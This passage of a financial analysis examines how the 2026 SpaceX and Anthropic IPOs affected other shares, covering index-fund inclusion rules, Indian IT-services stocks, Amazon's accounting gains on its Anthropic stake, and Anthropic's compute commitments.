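| Yardeni, three IPOs | $200 billion | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Cramer, five companies | $500 billion | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| Goldman Sachs, by 2027 | $1 trillion | 1.3% | 6.6% |

The last column uses Gabaix and Koijen's multiplier and assumes that buyers raise all the money by selling other shares. That assumption is certainly too pessimistic for the Goldman figure, because many holders will keep their shares when the lock-ups end. Others will sell and reinvest the proceeds in other companies, which keeps the money in the stock market.

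Jay Ritter, a University of Florida economist who has tracked IPOs for decades, was not worried about an oversupply even if the big AI developers listed. He saw no lack of demand for promising companies, according to Newcomer's *IPO Party Faces Down Volatility & Sinking SpaceX Shares*. SpaceX's first day supports his view, since investors bought $86 billion of shares and then bid the price up 19%.

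Ritter observed that first-day gains in 2026 had been above the historical average but that later trading had disappointed. In mid-July, only two of the ten biggest venture-backed companies to list in the past year were trading above their offer price. Cerebras, an AI chip maker, had fallen from a peak of $386 a share to $178.

Ritter does not really answer Cramer's question, though, because demand for a new share can be high when investors are selling old ones to buy it. Checking whether that happened requires looking at the other shares.

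### Space companies and chip makers

Shares in smaller space companies fell heavily. On SpaceX's first day of trading, Rocket Lab, which launches satellites, lost more than 9%, and AST SpaceMobile, which is building a satellite phone network, lost nearly 16%, according to Financial News' *Out with the Pretenders* (2026). By 25 June, Rocket Lab was down 40% from its early-June highs and AST SpaceMobile was down roughly 38% for the month, according to Webull (2026).

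Much of the fall in other space stocks came before SpaceX listed. In early June, when the offer price and date were already public, Webull reported that Rocket Lab had fallen 20% for the week and that Intuitive Machines, which builds lunar landers, had fallen 23% despite two new NASA contracts. A study of 12 June alone would have missed a large part of Rocket Lab's fall.

There are two good explanations. Investors who wanted to own a space company may have switched to SpaceX from its substitutes, as investors did in the emerging markets that Braun and Larrain studied. Or investors may have expected a richer SpaceX to take business from its rivals. We can't tell which explanation is right from Rocket Lab, because it is both a substitute and a rival.

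EchoStar was thought to own about 3% of SpaceX. SpaceX's market value rose by around $340 billion on its first day of trading, which should have added about $10 billion to the value of EchoStar's stake, yet EchoStar's shares fell 11%. Investors had probably been holding EchoStar as a way to own a little of SpaceX, and no longer needed it once they could buy SpaceX shares directly. Or they may have expected an even bigger first-day gain. In either case, EchoStar's shares had risen before the listing, as had Rocket Lab's, so part of June's fall reversed an earlier rise that SpaceX's IPO had probably helped to cause.

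Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, told Axios that the SpaceX IPO may have been when the market began to turn against the AI trade. He said investors sold their best-performing shares of the year, especially chip shares, to buy SpaceX, and that the same would happen twice more if Anthropic and OpenAI listed with small floats. Chip shares did drop sharply after 12 June.

The timing fits his account only loosely. Investors who received shares in the IPO had to pay for them by 15 June, so any forced selling should have come by then, with at least a partial rebound later. Instead, SpaceX was falling through July while AI shares were also under pressure. If money had been leaving chip makers for SpaceX, SpaceX should have held up better. Worries about interest rates and debt-funded AI spending are a simpler explanation, since they would hurt both at once. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Shares Close 19%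 Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026) described the successful debut as a relief to a market that AI optimism had driven higher.

Some funds surely sold chip shares to pay for SpaceX, but Axios had no figures for how much money moved, and the SpaceX sale was only about 0.1% of the US market. The listing is fairly strong evidence that a giant listing can hurt its closest substitutes, but weak evidence that it pulls money out of the rest of the market.

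### How soon index funds have to buy

Index funds buy a new share when it joins their index, whatever its price, so the date it joins matters. Before 2026, a new company had to wait at least three months to join the Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange. With SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI expected to list, Nasdaq and FTSE Russell, another index provider, shortened their waits. S&P Dow Jones Indices kept its existing wait for the S&P 500.

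| Index | Earliest entry for a giant IPO | Treatment of a small float | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell US indexes | After 5 trading days | Float must reach 5% within 12 months; weight follows float | After the close on 26 June |
| MSCI Global Standard | After 10 trading days | Weight follows float | 29 June |
| Nasdaq-100 | After 15 trading days | Weight counts at most three times the float | 7 July |
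| S&P 500 | After 12 months | Float must be at least 10% | Not eligible |

If a newly listed company would rank among the 40 largest in the index at the end of its seventh trading day, Nasdaq adds it after the fifteenth (Nasdaq, 2026). Nasdaq also replaced its 10% minimum float with a limit on weight. A company worth $1 trillion, all of it in listed shares, with a 6% float would have a float worth $60 billion. The index would count the company at three times that, or $180 billion, which in March would have given it a weight of about 1%. If funds with $600 billion track the index, they would have to buy $6 billion of the shares, a tenth of the float.

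FTSE Russell's *Russell US Equity Indexes* (2026) estimated in May that SpaceX would make up only 0.11% of the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies. SpaceX listed just before one of the index's regular reshuffles, so it could not use the five-day route and joined in the reshuffle instead. MSCI, whose indexes guide funds with about $5.79 trillion, kept its existing rule for large IPOs, according to Randewich's *MSCI confirms early index inclusion rules ahead of SpaceX IPO*. Stocktwits' *SpaceX Closes Up 19%* (2026) gives the actual inclusion dates for both.

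S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) considered exceptions to the S&P 500's entry rules for giant companies and rejected them on 4 June. A company must meet conditions on trading history and float, and must have made a profit in its latest quarter and over its last four quarters combined. SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025, and analysts at Evercore ISI expected no annual profit before 2027, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX and Other Mega IPOs May Wait Years* (2026). Funds that copy the S&P 500 therefore did not need to buy SpaceX or sell other shares to make room for it.

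Estimates of how much the other index funds bought vary. Quartz (2026) reported that products tracking the Nasdaq-100 held about $800 billion and that J.P. Morgan expected SpaceX to make up 1.3% of the index. That implies about $10 billion of purchases, but J.P. Morgan estimated $4.3 billion, perhaps because it counted fewer funds. Yu's *Early Inclusion of SpaceX in Major Indices Sparks Warning of 'Reflexive Loop'* (2026) reported that the forecasting firm Intropic expected passive funds across all indexes to own about 30% of the float within 15 days. That stake would be worth $26 billion at the offer price. *SpaceX Joins the Russell 1000* (2026) gives a similar figure, $25 billion, for forced buying.

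Yu's article also included a warning that early entry could artificially inflate SpaceX's price. Any such increase was brief, and by 15 July the shares had fallen about 13% since joining the Nasdaq-100. Traders knew the entry date well in advance, and those who had bought early to sell to index funds had no reason to keep the shares afterwards.

The effect on the other companies in the Nasdaq-100 must have been tiny. The index counted SpaceX at about $300 billion and gave it a weight of 1.3%, which implies a total index value of around $23 trillion, so even $10 billion of selling would have been less than 0.05% of the index. MSCI's *What the SpaceX IPO Means for Investors* (2026) simulated adding SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI to MSCI's US index and found a combined weight below 1.2%, compared with 7.7% for the chip maker Nvidia.

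Index funds will buy more shares as lock-ups expire. Nasdaq updates floats every quarter, and a bigger float raises the weight of any company whose float is below a third of its shares. In Nasdaq's example, index funds would buy roughly $1 of stock for every $10 that became tradable. These purchases would absorb part of the supply that worried Goldman, but the funds would have to sell some of their other holdings to make them.

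### The short seller's argument

Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. On 7 June Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, set out their case against the AI listings in *The short seller's argument nobody on the coming mega IPO roadshow wants* (2026). He argued that AI developers are built to serve the top 15% of the world market, companies with fast networks, skilled staff and generous budgets. Even those customers were struggling to get a return on their spending. Meanwhile, models that anyone can download were pushing down the price of running AI by an estimated 30% to 50% a year, which limits the profit any developer can make.

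He also pointed to the cost of the data centers. The consultancy Bain & Company estimated that AI would need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to justify its spending on computing, and expected revenue to fall $800 billion short. Oracle had taken on $248 billion of data-center leases lasting 15 to 19 years, while its customers' contracts often ran for five years. If the customers did not renew, Oracle would still owe the rent. This part of the argument bears most on other companies' shares, because weak revenue at AI developers would threaten their suppliers whether or not the developers went public.

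Chakravorti conceded that the listings might still succeed, since Anthropic could win over enough businesses and OpenAI could start meeting the revenue targets it had been missing. Growth in demand is a stronger answer to the concern about falling prices. If prices fall by 40% a year, sales volume has to grow by 67% to keep revenue level. Anthropic's revenue had grown more than tenfold in each of the three years to February, so its customers' use of AI had far outpaced any such fall. That growth does not prove that the company can make a profit, and it could not continue at the same rate for long.

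His alternative, that investors look for less glamorous needs such as modernizing the old COBOL code that still runs many banks, is less convincing. Anthropic was already going after that work, and IBM's shares had fallen sharply in February for that reason. He also held up Cisco, which sold the internet's routers, as the sort of company investors should have bought in 1999. Cisco did earn lasting revenue from the internet, but its shares lost more than 80% of their value after the market peaked in 2000.

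## August and September 2026: a $2 trillion expectation and the sorting of winners from losers

Expectations for Anthropic remained high after SpaceX's shares fell below their offer price. In mid-August, six Anthropic backers told the Financial Times that they expected the company to list in October at $2 trillion or more, according to Dina's *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch* (2026). That was more than double its May valuation of $965 billion and would have beaten SpaceX's record of $1.77 trillion.

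Anthropic had not announced a target valuation, and several of the investors said that senior executives had not settled on one even in private. The $2 trillion figure therefore came from the investors' own models. Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan were already leading the offering, which made a listing likely.

The six backers owned the shares they were valuing, and investors who hope to sell at $2 trillion have a reason to cite that figure. They were also a small sample. Anthropic had roughly 300 investors by September and OpenAI roughly 230, with at least 95 holding both, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger*. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) still used the $2 trillion figure on 27 October, about three weeks before the IPO valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, fully diluted.

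### Forty-three times sales

A $2 trillion valuation is about 43 times Anthropic's annualised revenue for May of $47 billion, the latest figure the company itself had disclosed. One strong month can raise an annualised figure, and for a company growing this fast, the multiple depends heavily on the period chosen.

| Revenue figure | Amount | $2 trillion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Year to June 2026, highest likely total | $21 billion | 96 |
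| Expected second-quarter revenue, times four | $44 billion | 46 |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue, May | $47 billion | 43 |
| Outside estimate of annualised revenue, July | $74 billion | 27 |
| Investors' forecast of annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $100 billion to $120 billion | 17 to 20 |
| Projected revenue for 2028 | $190 billion to $200 billion | 10 to 11 |

Anthropic's revenue for the year to June 2026 was probably below about $21 billion. *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings* (Gerut, 2026) cites a report that second-quarter revenue would more than double to $10.9 billion, which puts the first quarter below $5.5 billion. Annualised revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, so the second half of that year probably brought in less than $4.5 billion. The July estimate came from the data firm TickerTrends, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI confirmed it. *Anthropic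 and the Mega-IPO March Set to Rewire Capital Flows* (Evalueserve) gives the 2028 projection that some bankers and investors used to support the $2 trillion expectation.

Dina points out that Palantir and the cloud company Nebius had traded at about 55 times revenue during the year, compared with 43 for Anthropic. Those two are among the most highly priced AI shares, and a small company can grow into such a multiple more easily than one that would already be among the largest in the world. Companies worth more than $2 trillion make a better comparison. Based on Gerut's figures, Nvidia was worth about 23 times the revenue of its last full financial year, and Alphabet and Apple about 11 times each. Those multiples use a full year of past sales, so the comparable figure for Anthropic is the 96 in the table.

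Anthropic would have needed revenue of about $182 billion, nearly four times the May figure, to bring a $2 trillion valuation down to 11 times sales. Its annualised revenue had grown more than fivefold between the end of 2025 and mid-May, so a repeat of that growth would have been enough. Even then, a buyer at $2 trillion would have earned nothing, because the valuation would not have risen. For the buyer to earn 10% a year, Anthropic would have had to be worth $2.66 trillion after three years. At 11 times sales, that would have required revenue of $242 billion, or growth of about 73% a year from the May level. This is much slower than Anthropic had been growing, but very few companies of that size have sustained such a rate.

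To justify a $2 trillion valuation, Anthropic would need profit as well as sales growth. The average Nasdaq-100 company traded at about 34 times its past year's earnings and 25 times its expected earnings. At those multiples, Gerut calculated, Anthropic would need to earn $59 billion to $79 billion a year, which is a net margin of 32% to 43% on revenue of $182 billion. Alphabet's net margin was 33%. Anthropic was only expecting its first operating profit in the second quarter, and operating profit is calculated before interest and tax are deducted.

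One backer told the Financial Times that a company growing 800% a year should trade at 30 times revenue or more, which would make Anthropic worth at least $3 trillion. That valuation requires $100 billion in revenue, which Anthropic had not reached. Thirty times the $47 billion it had disclosed is $1.4 trillion, close to its eventual IPO valuation.

There were also signs that customers might not keep increasing their spending so quickly. Hours after Anthropic's confidential filing in June, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had called companies' complaints about the cost of AI "fair criticism", Fortune reported.

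### Combined values for Anthropic and OpenAI

Estimates of the two companies' combined value could differ by $1 trillion, depending on which valuations were used. Outlook Business put the total at more than $1.8 trillion in July, which matches the valuations from their last private rounds, $965 billion for Anthropic and $852 billion for OpenAI. Using the August expectation of $2 trillion for Anthropic instead gives about $2.85 trillion.

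A combined figure in between, such as $2.3 trillion, has no obvious basis in that summer's valuations. With OpenAI at $852 billion, it would put Anthropic at about $1.45 trillion, close to November's IPO price but far below what the backers expected in August. With Anthropic at $2 trillion, it would leave only $300 billion for OpenAI, about a third of its valuation in its last round. Some totals of this size also include other companies. Evalueserve's $2.17 trillion covers Anthropic, OpenAI, the data company Databricks and the payments company Stripe at their private valuations.

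The higher expected valuation mattered for other shares mainly because it implied a bigger sale. At $2 trillion, selling 10% of Anthropic would have raised $200 billion, nearly twice what the company later raised from its public offering and private placement combined.

### How published accounts could sort companies

Some commentators expected the listings to test AI companies' finances. A private company can publish only its favorable figures, but a listed one has to report revenue, costs and losses every quarter under common rules. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* argued that going public would force Anthropic to become more financially disciplined, at a time when its business customers were also asking what they got for their AI spending.

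If the accounts show how much customers pay for AI, what they use it for and how much of the money goes to suppliers, investors can work out which other companies gain from AI and which lose, and value their shares accordingly. Evan Schlossman of Neostellar Capital, whose fund owns OpenAI shares, told Gerut that he would look first at how Anthropic's prospectus defines revenue and then at computing power: how much Anthropic could count on over the next two years, whether it owned or leased the machines, and how long the leases ran. A long lease gives Anthropic predictable costs and the cloud company predictable income.

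| Shares | If the accounts show strong growth and large computing orders | If they show slowing growth or unaffordable costs |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Rise, especially Anthropic's suppliers | Fall |
| Cloud companies | Rise, especially those with long contracts | Fall, since a large customer may not be able to pay |
| Business software | Fall where Claude can replace the product | Rise |
| IT services | Fall where revenue depends on hours billed | Rise |

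The predictions for IT services are based on the industry charging for staff time. Bessemer Venture Partners, a venture capital firm, considers the companies most dependent on hourly billing the most exposed, because AI systems improve with use and can grow without extra staff. Bessemer invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Ventura Securities, an Indian broker, suggested in *OpenAI and Anthropic competing in the trillion-dollar AI IPO race* that the listings themselves could affect Indian IT shares.

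But strong growth at Anthropic might be good for IT services. Sunil Subramaniam, founder of Sense and Simplicity, said in Business Standard's *FPIs pile into financials, extend IT buying in first half of August* (2026) that investors had become less worried about billed hours. He said they had moved towards something like Nilekani's view, that clients would need the large IT companies' help to use AI. If both a rise and a fall in IT shares can count as sorting, the claim that the market is sorting winners from losers predicts very little.

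It still makes two testable predictions about share prices. Prices should move when the accounts are published, and the prices of companies in the same industry should diverge, because the accounts show investors how the companies differ. August and September are a problem for the first prediction, because Anthropic's draft prospectus was confidential until late October and investors had only leaks, company announcements and outside estimates. They could trade on a guess about the accounts, but they couldn't know whether the accounts would turn out better or worse than other investors expected.

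### IT-services shares from June to December

The Nifty IT index lost nearly 30% in the first half of 2026. Most of the loss came in February, before either AI company had filed. In July, the month after both filings, the index gained 16.7%. Business Standard attributed the recovery to doubts about the prices of AI and chip shares, which made IT shares look cheap in comparison after their fall.

Foreign portfolio investors (FPIs), the overseas holders of Indian securities, sold IT shares for most of the first half of the year. But they bought a net 33 billion rupees of them in the second half of July and another 25 billion in the first half of August, when the $2 trillion expectation became public. These figures show no sign that funds were selling Indian IT shares to raise money for Anthropic shares.

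The Nifty IT's gains did not last. Its 30% fall and subsequent 16.7% rise had left it about 18% down for the year. On 16 November, after a very strong October, it was still down 15.7%, according to Business Standard's *Nifty IT rebounds 21% in over 4 months* (2026). Unless it moved a great deal in early November, it must have lost about a tenth of its value in August and September.

August and September offer the strongest support for the claim that the listings pushed down IT shares, because the expected size of Anthropic's sale had just doubled. But IT shares also had ordinary reasons to fall. Three of five large Indian IT companies had cut their full-year revenue guidance, and the brokerage ICICI Securities expected most of the large companies to grow more slowly than in the year before, according to Business Today's *Coforge, Mphasis among 3 midcap IT stocks to consider* (2026). The companies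 were still signing contracts, but these brought in less revenue than their size suggested. These problems are enough to explain a fall of a tenth without Anthropic's IPO, though the IPO may also have had some effect.

October is much harder to reconcile with the claim. The backers had expected the IPO that month, so any pressure from the approaching listing should have been near its peak. Instead the Nifty IT rose 17.69%, from 27,704.80 to 32,606.90, according to EconoTimes' *India’s Nifty IT Climbs 17.69% in October, Outpacing Major Benchmarks* (2026). TCS gained 22% by 22 October. EconoTimes' *India’s Nifty IT Index Gains 16% From Sept. 30 Through Oct. 22* (2026) reported that Reuters and The Economic Times gave quarterly results as one reason for the gains, although growth was uneven across the companies.

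| Date | News about the listings | IT-services shares | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early June | Confidential filings by Anthropic and OpenAI | Nifty IT nearly 30% down for the year by the end of June | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model |
| July | SpaceX falls below its offer price | Nifty IT up 16.7% | AI and chip shares fall |
| August and September | $2 trillion expectation | Nifty IT down by something like a tenth | Cuts to IT companies' revenue guidance |
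| 1 to 22 October | IPO still ahead | Nifty IT up 15.8% | Quarterly results |
| 27 October | Anthropic's prospectus | Infosys down 2.3%, TCS down 2.1% during trading | At least four brokerages downgrade Infosys |
| 20 November | Day after Anthropic's first trading | Nifty IT up more than 1% during trading | AI shares fall worldwide |
| 23 November | None | Nifty IT up 2%, TCS up 4.6% during trading | Nvidia had lost about 14% on 20 November |
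| 1 December | None | Nifty IT down more than 1% during trading | AI shares recover |

### Filings, new models or quarterly results

In June, OpenAI filed to list its shares and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, both within about ten days of Anthropic's own filing. An analyst at Kotak Securities worried that AI was raising productivity in software engineering much faster than in other fields, according to Business Today's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5* (2026). Such gains directly threaten companies that sell engineers' time, as February's tools had, whereas a confidential filing revealed nothing about what Claude could do. The new model is therefore the more plausible cause of any fall that month, but the events were too close together to prove it.

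The fall on 27 October has the clearest link to the IPO. Business Today's *Infosys, TCS, Coforge shares* (2026) connected it with Anthropic's filing, which had just given investors their first full look at the company's accounts. The drop in Infosys is poor evidence of this link because the downgrades could also explain it. TCS fell almost as much, but it had risen so steeply in the previous weeks that some holders may have been taking profits.

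Even if the prospectus caused all of the 2% fall in TCS, the effect was small, since these shares could easily move that much on results or a change of mood about AI. It also did not spread into a lasting decline, as the Nifty IT ended that week 1.6% above its 22 October level.

Quarterly results fit October well but not July, when the shares rose even though companies were cutting their guidance around that time. The wider AI trade fits both months. In October, an Indian index of AI-linked companies fell 3.79% and the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Nifty AI Catalysts Fell 3.79% in October 2026* (2026). Goldman Sachs found that Indian IT-services shares beat the Nifty by 14 percentage points that month, while shares in companies that help to build AI lagged it by 6. Those AI shares had beaten the Nifty by 76 percentage points in the first nine months of the year, according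 to Dhruvaraj's *Global sell-off in AI stocks over ROI concerns* (2026).

Indian commentators call this the reverse AI trade. Investors move money into IT services when they lose faith in AI shares, and out again when they regain it. The brokerage Anand Rathi gave a business reason for the switch to IT companies, saying they hold more cash than debt and can earn money from installing AI without building the data centers it runs on.

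The pattern continued after Anthropic listed. The Nifty IT rose on 20 November while AI shares were falling around the world, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *IT Stocks* (2026). Business Today's *TCS, TechM, Infosys, LTM, Mphasis* (2026) reported further gains on 23 November, led by TCS. The Nifty IT fell on 1 December while AI shares were recovering, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *IT Stock* (2026).

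If a successful IPO hurt IT-services companies, 20 November should have been a bad day for them. Anthropic's sale may even have helped Indian IT a little, if it contributed to the fall in AI shares.

The November gains look less impressive beside those of the wider Indian market. The Nifty 50 rose 14% in the month, its best November in at least two decades, according to The New Indian Express' *A November to remember* (2026). The reverse AI trade explains which way IT shares moved on particular days, but TCS traded at 2,484.60 rupees on 23 November, almost exactly its price during the 27 October fall.

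### Did the accounts sort anything?

A few share price moves fit the sorting claim. TCS and Infosys fell when the prospectus appeared, while Claude's revenue was growing very fast. On 11 November, shares in two Indian suppliers of AI computing, Netweb and E2E Networks, rose as much as 9% on excitement about the IPO, according to Moneycontrol Hindi. But the American cloud company CoreWeave had just reported strong results, which would have lifted such shares anyway.

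Chip shares do not fit this pattern nearly as well. *Anthropic's $83 IPO* (Singh, 2026) reports that Nvidia fell about 14% and its competitor AMD about 13% on 20 November. Anthropic's accounts had been public for more than three weeks by then, and AI shares had begun to fall before the company's first day of trading. Nvidia also faced a reported accounting investigation, but AMD, which did not, fell almost as much. Investors seem to have been selling chip makers as a group rather than using new information to tell them apart.

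The case for sorting is stronger among the AI developers themselves, since they sell similar products and investors can compare their accounts almost line by line. Avery Marquez of Renaissance Capital, a research firm that follows IPOs, told Gerut in August that the first to file would set the measures for the next, and that going second would not help OpenAI. Schlossman thought strong demand for Anthropic would raise the value of his OpenAI shares. By December, *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) described Anthropic and Google as the two contenders and OpenAI as at risk of having to raise money at a lower valuation than before.

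## July to November 2026: shareholders and suppliers of the AI companies

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia all own stakes in AI developers and sell computing power or chips to such companies. News about Anthropic's value could therefore move their shares through the stakes, the orders, or both. The stakes drew more attention at first because they produced some very odd profits.

### Amazon's $53 billion gain

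On 30 July Amazon (2026) reported net income of $62.6 billion for the three months to June, up from $18.2 billion a year earlier. The total included $53.4 billion of pre-tax income from outside its operations, which Amazon attributed "primarily" to its investments in Anthropic.

A private company's shares have no daily price. Under US accounting rules, an owner can usually record such a stake at cost until someone pays a new price for the same or similar shares, and must then revalue it. Suppose a company pays $1 billion for 5% of a start-up, and other investors later buy new shares at a price that values the existing shares at $60 billion. The 5% stake is then worth $3 billion, and its owner records a mark-to-market gain of $2 billion.

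The new price came from Anthropic's May round, which valued the existing shares at $900 billion before the new money, up from $380 billion in February. If all of Amazon's $53.4 billion came from Anthropic, it equalled about 10% of that rise.

Amazon's $53.4 billion gain did not depend on how its shops and cloud business performed, though both did well that spring. Operating income, the profit from running the business, rose 43% to $27.5 billion, and sales at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rose 37%. Amazon's cash-flow statement subtracts the gain from net income because none of it arrived as cash.

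Amazon's earnings per share were $5.75, while analysts had forecast $1.82. The two figures are not comparable because the forecast excluded the Anthropic gain, according to Rivkin's *Amazon.com (AMZN:NASDAQ)* (2026). Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026) also warned S&P Global's readers about the size of the apparent surprise. Amazon's tax rate was about 22.5% that quarter, so the $53.4 billion gain was worth roughly $41 billion after tax, or $3.80 a share. Without the gain, earnings were $1.95 a share, 7% above the forecast.

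| Quarter of 2026 | Operating income | Main items outside operations | Reported earnings per share | Approximate earnings per share from operations alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $23.9 billion | Gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic | $2.78 | $1.65 |
| April to June | $27.5 billion | Gain of $53.4 billion, mostly on Anthropic | $5.75 | $1.95 |
| July to September | $28.1 billion | Net expense of $1.2 billion | $1.89 | $1.98 |

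The March figures come from Amazon (2026). The last column applies each quarter's tax rate to that quarter's operating income. The resulting figure rises slowly, while the reported figure doubles and then falls by two-thirds.

### When the gains stopped

Investors spent much of the third quarter discussing a $2 trillion valuation for Anthropic, but no transaction had taken place at that valuation, and Amazon booked no comparable gain. Amazon earned $1.89 a share, less than the $1.96 analysts expected, according to *Anthropic's $2.5 Trillion IPO Dream* (Duprey, 2026).

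Amazon's shortfall in earnings per share came from outside its operations. Operating income exceeded $26.5 billion, the top of the range that Amazon had forecast in July, while the net expense outside operations reduced earnings by about 9 cents a share, slightly more than the shortfall. Amazon (2026) also reported that net income had fallen 2% from a year earlier, because the 2025 quarter had included $9.5 billion of gains on Anthropic. Without those gains, net income would have risen by roughly half.

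Amazon's shares still dropped 7% in after-hours trading on 29 October. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) attributed the drop to worries about the core business and about cash. Over the previous twelve months, Amazon's spending on property and equipment had exceeded the cash from its operations by $42.4 billion, and a paper gain on Anthropic provided no cash to cover the difference.

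Anthropic's rising value, which gave Amazon a gain, produced a loss in Anthropic's own accounts. Some investors had lent Anthropic money through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Until they convert, the borrower may have to record them as a debt that grows as the shares become more valuable. Anthropic therefore reported a net loss of $66.3 billion for the second quarter, despite an operating profit of $974 million, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, dismissed Anthropic's large first-half loss for this reason and added that the notes had in effect already converted.

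Anthropic's net loss was still $23.3 billion in the third quarter, partly because it revalued its notes again. Amazon booked no matching gain, probably because it could wait for a new transaction before updating its valuation, while Anthropic had to re-estimate the value of its notes every quarter.

Anthropic's IPO is likely to make Amazon's profits more erratic, because a listed company's shares are repriced every trading day. If Amazon owns 10% of a company worth $1.5 trillion, a 10% move in the share price changes Amazon's pre-tax profit by $15 billion, more than half of its third-quarter operating income. In 2022, losses on its stake in Rivian, an electric-vehicle maker, gave Amazon a net loss even though its operations made money.

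### The other shareholders

Fortune (2026) named Amazon and Google as the early investors with the most to gain from Anthropic's IPO. *3 Stocks Poised to Make Billions from the Anthropic IPO* (Ehsan, 2026) put Amazon's stake at up to 21% and the stake of Google's parent company, Alphabet, at 15%. At the May valuation, those stakes would have been worth about $203 billion and $145 billion.

The 21% figure looks high because Amazon's reported gain fits a stake of about 10%. Accounting may explain part of the gap. Changes in the value of convertible notes can stay out of reported profit until the notes convert, and Amazon's $8 billion of Anthropic notes were still converting into non-voting preferred shares, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* in the newsletter capefearadvisors. A range of 10% to 21% is safer than either figure.

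Microsoft's financial interest in Anthropic was far smaller than Amazon's. Duprey reports that Microsoft gained $3.2 billion on Anthropic in the June quarter, about 6% of Amazon's gain and less than 0.1% of Microsoft's $3.7 trillion market value in August. A change in Anthropic's valuation could affect a headline about Microsoft's quarterly profit, but hardly its share price.

### $895 billion of computing commitments

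For most of these companies, orders from AI developers matter more than stakes in them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, gave investors their first detailed account of what the company had promised to pay. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put the cloud purchases at at least $475 billion and the total, including chip leases, at up to $750 billion.

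An amended filing on 2 November raised Anthropic's total compute commitments to $895.4 billion. Of that, $69.8 billion was due within twelve months of 30 September and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest was due between 2031 and 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that a further amendment on 10 November put the total at $900.9 billion and the next year's payments at $70.7 billion.

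These are future payments for services and leases, including data centers that do not operate yet, so they are not ordinary debts. Contracts worth $213.8 billion include a termination right or take effect only if the supplier first obtains financing, sites or permits. Those contracts account for only $4.3 billion of the next year's payments. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expected to pay under agreements without a fixed price.

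Anthropic could afford the first year of its computing payments. Its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion is $68 billion annualised, about the same as the payments due that year, and Mowshowitz found that it had $131 billion on hand before the IPO. The later payments are harder to afford, averaging $116 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. That is 1.7 times the annualised third-quarter revenue, and Anthropic has other expenses besides computing.

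Anthropic's customers have promised much less. About 80% of revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut back or leave at short notice. In June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue still to earn, Kahn reports. It was trying to move large customers to multiyear contracts with minimum payments by offering lower prices.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had explained in December 2025 that the company has to order capacity years before it knows how much customers will want. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. Amodei said the company plans for growth near the tenth percentile of its forecasts, a level it expects to exceed nine times out of ten. That is reassuring if the forecasts are good, but nobody has much experience forecasting a business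 that grows this fast.

Ordering too little computing can also be expensive. Anthropic went from an operating profit in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, after spending $5 billion on short-term computing, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

The same commitment can matter much more to one supplier than to another. Anthropic has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, and must pay most of it whether or not it uses the capacity. The Amazon figure seems to include an April agreement that SiliconANGLE (2026) described as more than $100 billion over ten years. Spread evenly over ten years, $110 billion is $11 billion a year, about 6% of AWS's current annualised sales. Amazon could lose that income and still have a fast-growing cloud business. SpaceX, which is much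 smaller, expected $1.25 billion a month from Anthropic through 2029. TeraWulf, a small data-center operator, had leased out about 401 megawatts at a site in Kentucky for twenty years and had far fewer other customers.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts on 26 August that the leading AI developers were "growing faster than what their balance sheets and credit profiles can support". Duprey reports that Nvidia had committed nearly $50 billion to such companies and expected those it supports with its own balance sheet to provide about a quarter of its business in the following year. Gerut puts Nvidia's revenue in its last full financial year at $215.9 billion, a quarter of which would be about $54 billion.

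Critics call this circular financing. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI developer, which spends all the money on the chip maker's chips. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of profit before overheads. But it has $3 billion less cash, and its profit depends entirely on the value of the shares. If the developer prospers, the result is the same as if the chip maker had earned an ordinary profit and invested it, but if the developer fails and the shares become worthless, the chip maker will have received nothing for its chips.

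The reported sales can raise the chip maker's share price. The new chips may also help the developer raise money at a higher valuation, which raises the value of the chip maker's stake. Makers of telecoms equipment lent heavily to their customers in the late 1990s and lost billions when many of those customers failed after 2000.

Amazon's arrangements have some of these features. Besides the $8 billion of notes, Amazon has an option to invest up to $5 billion more in Anthropic and provides a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Ehsan estimates that Amazon could invest about $33 billion in total, $20 billion of which depends on commercial milestones. Even the full amount would cover only 30% of the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon.

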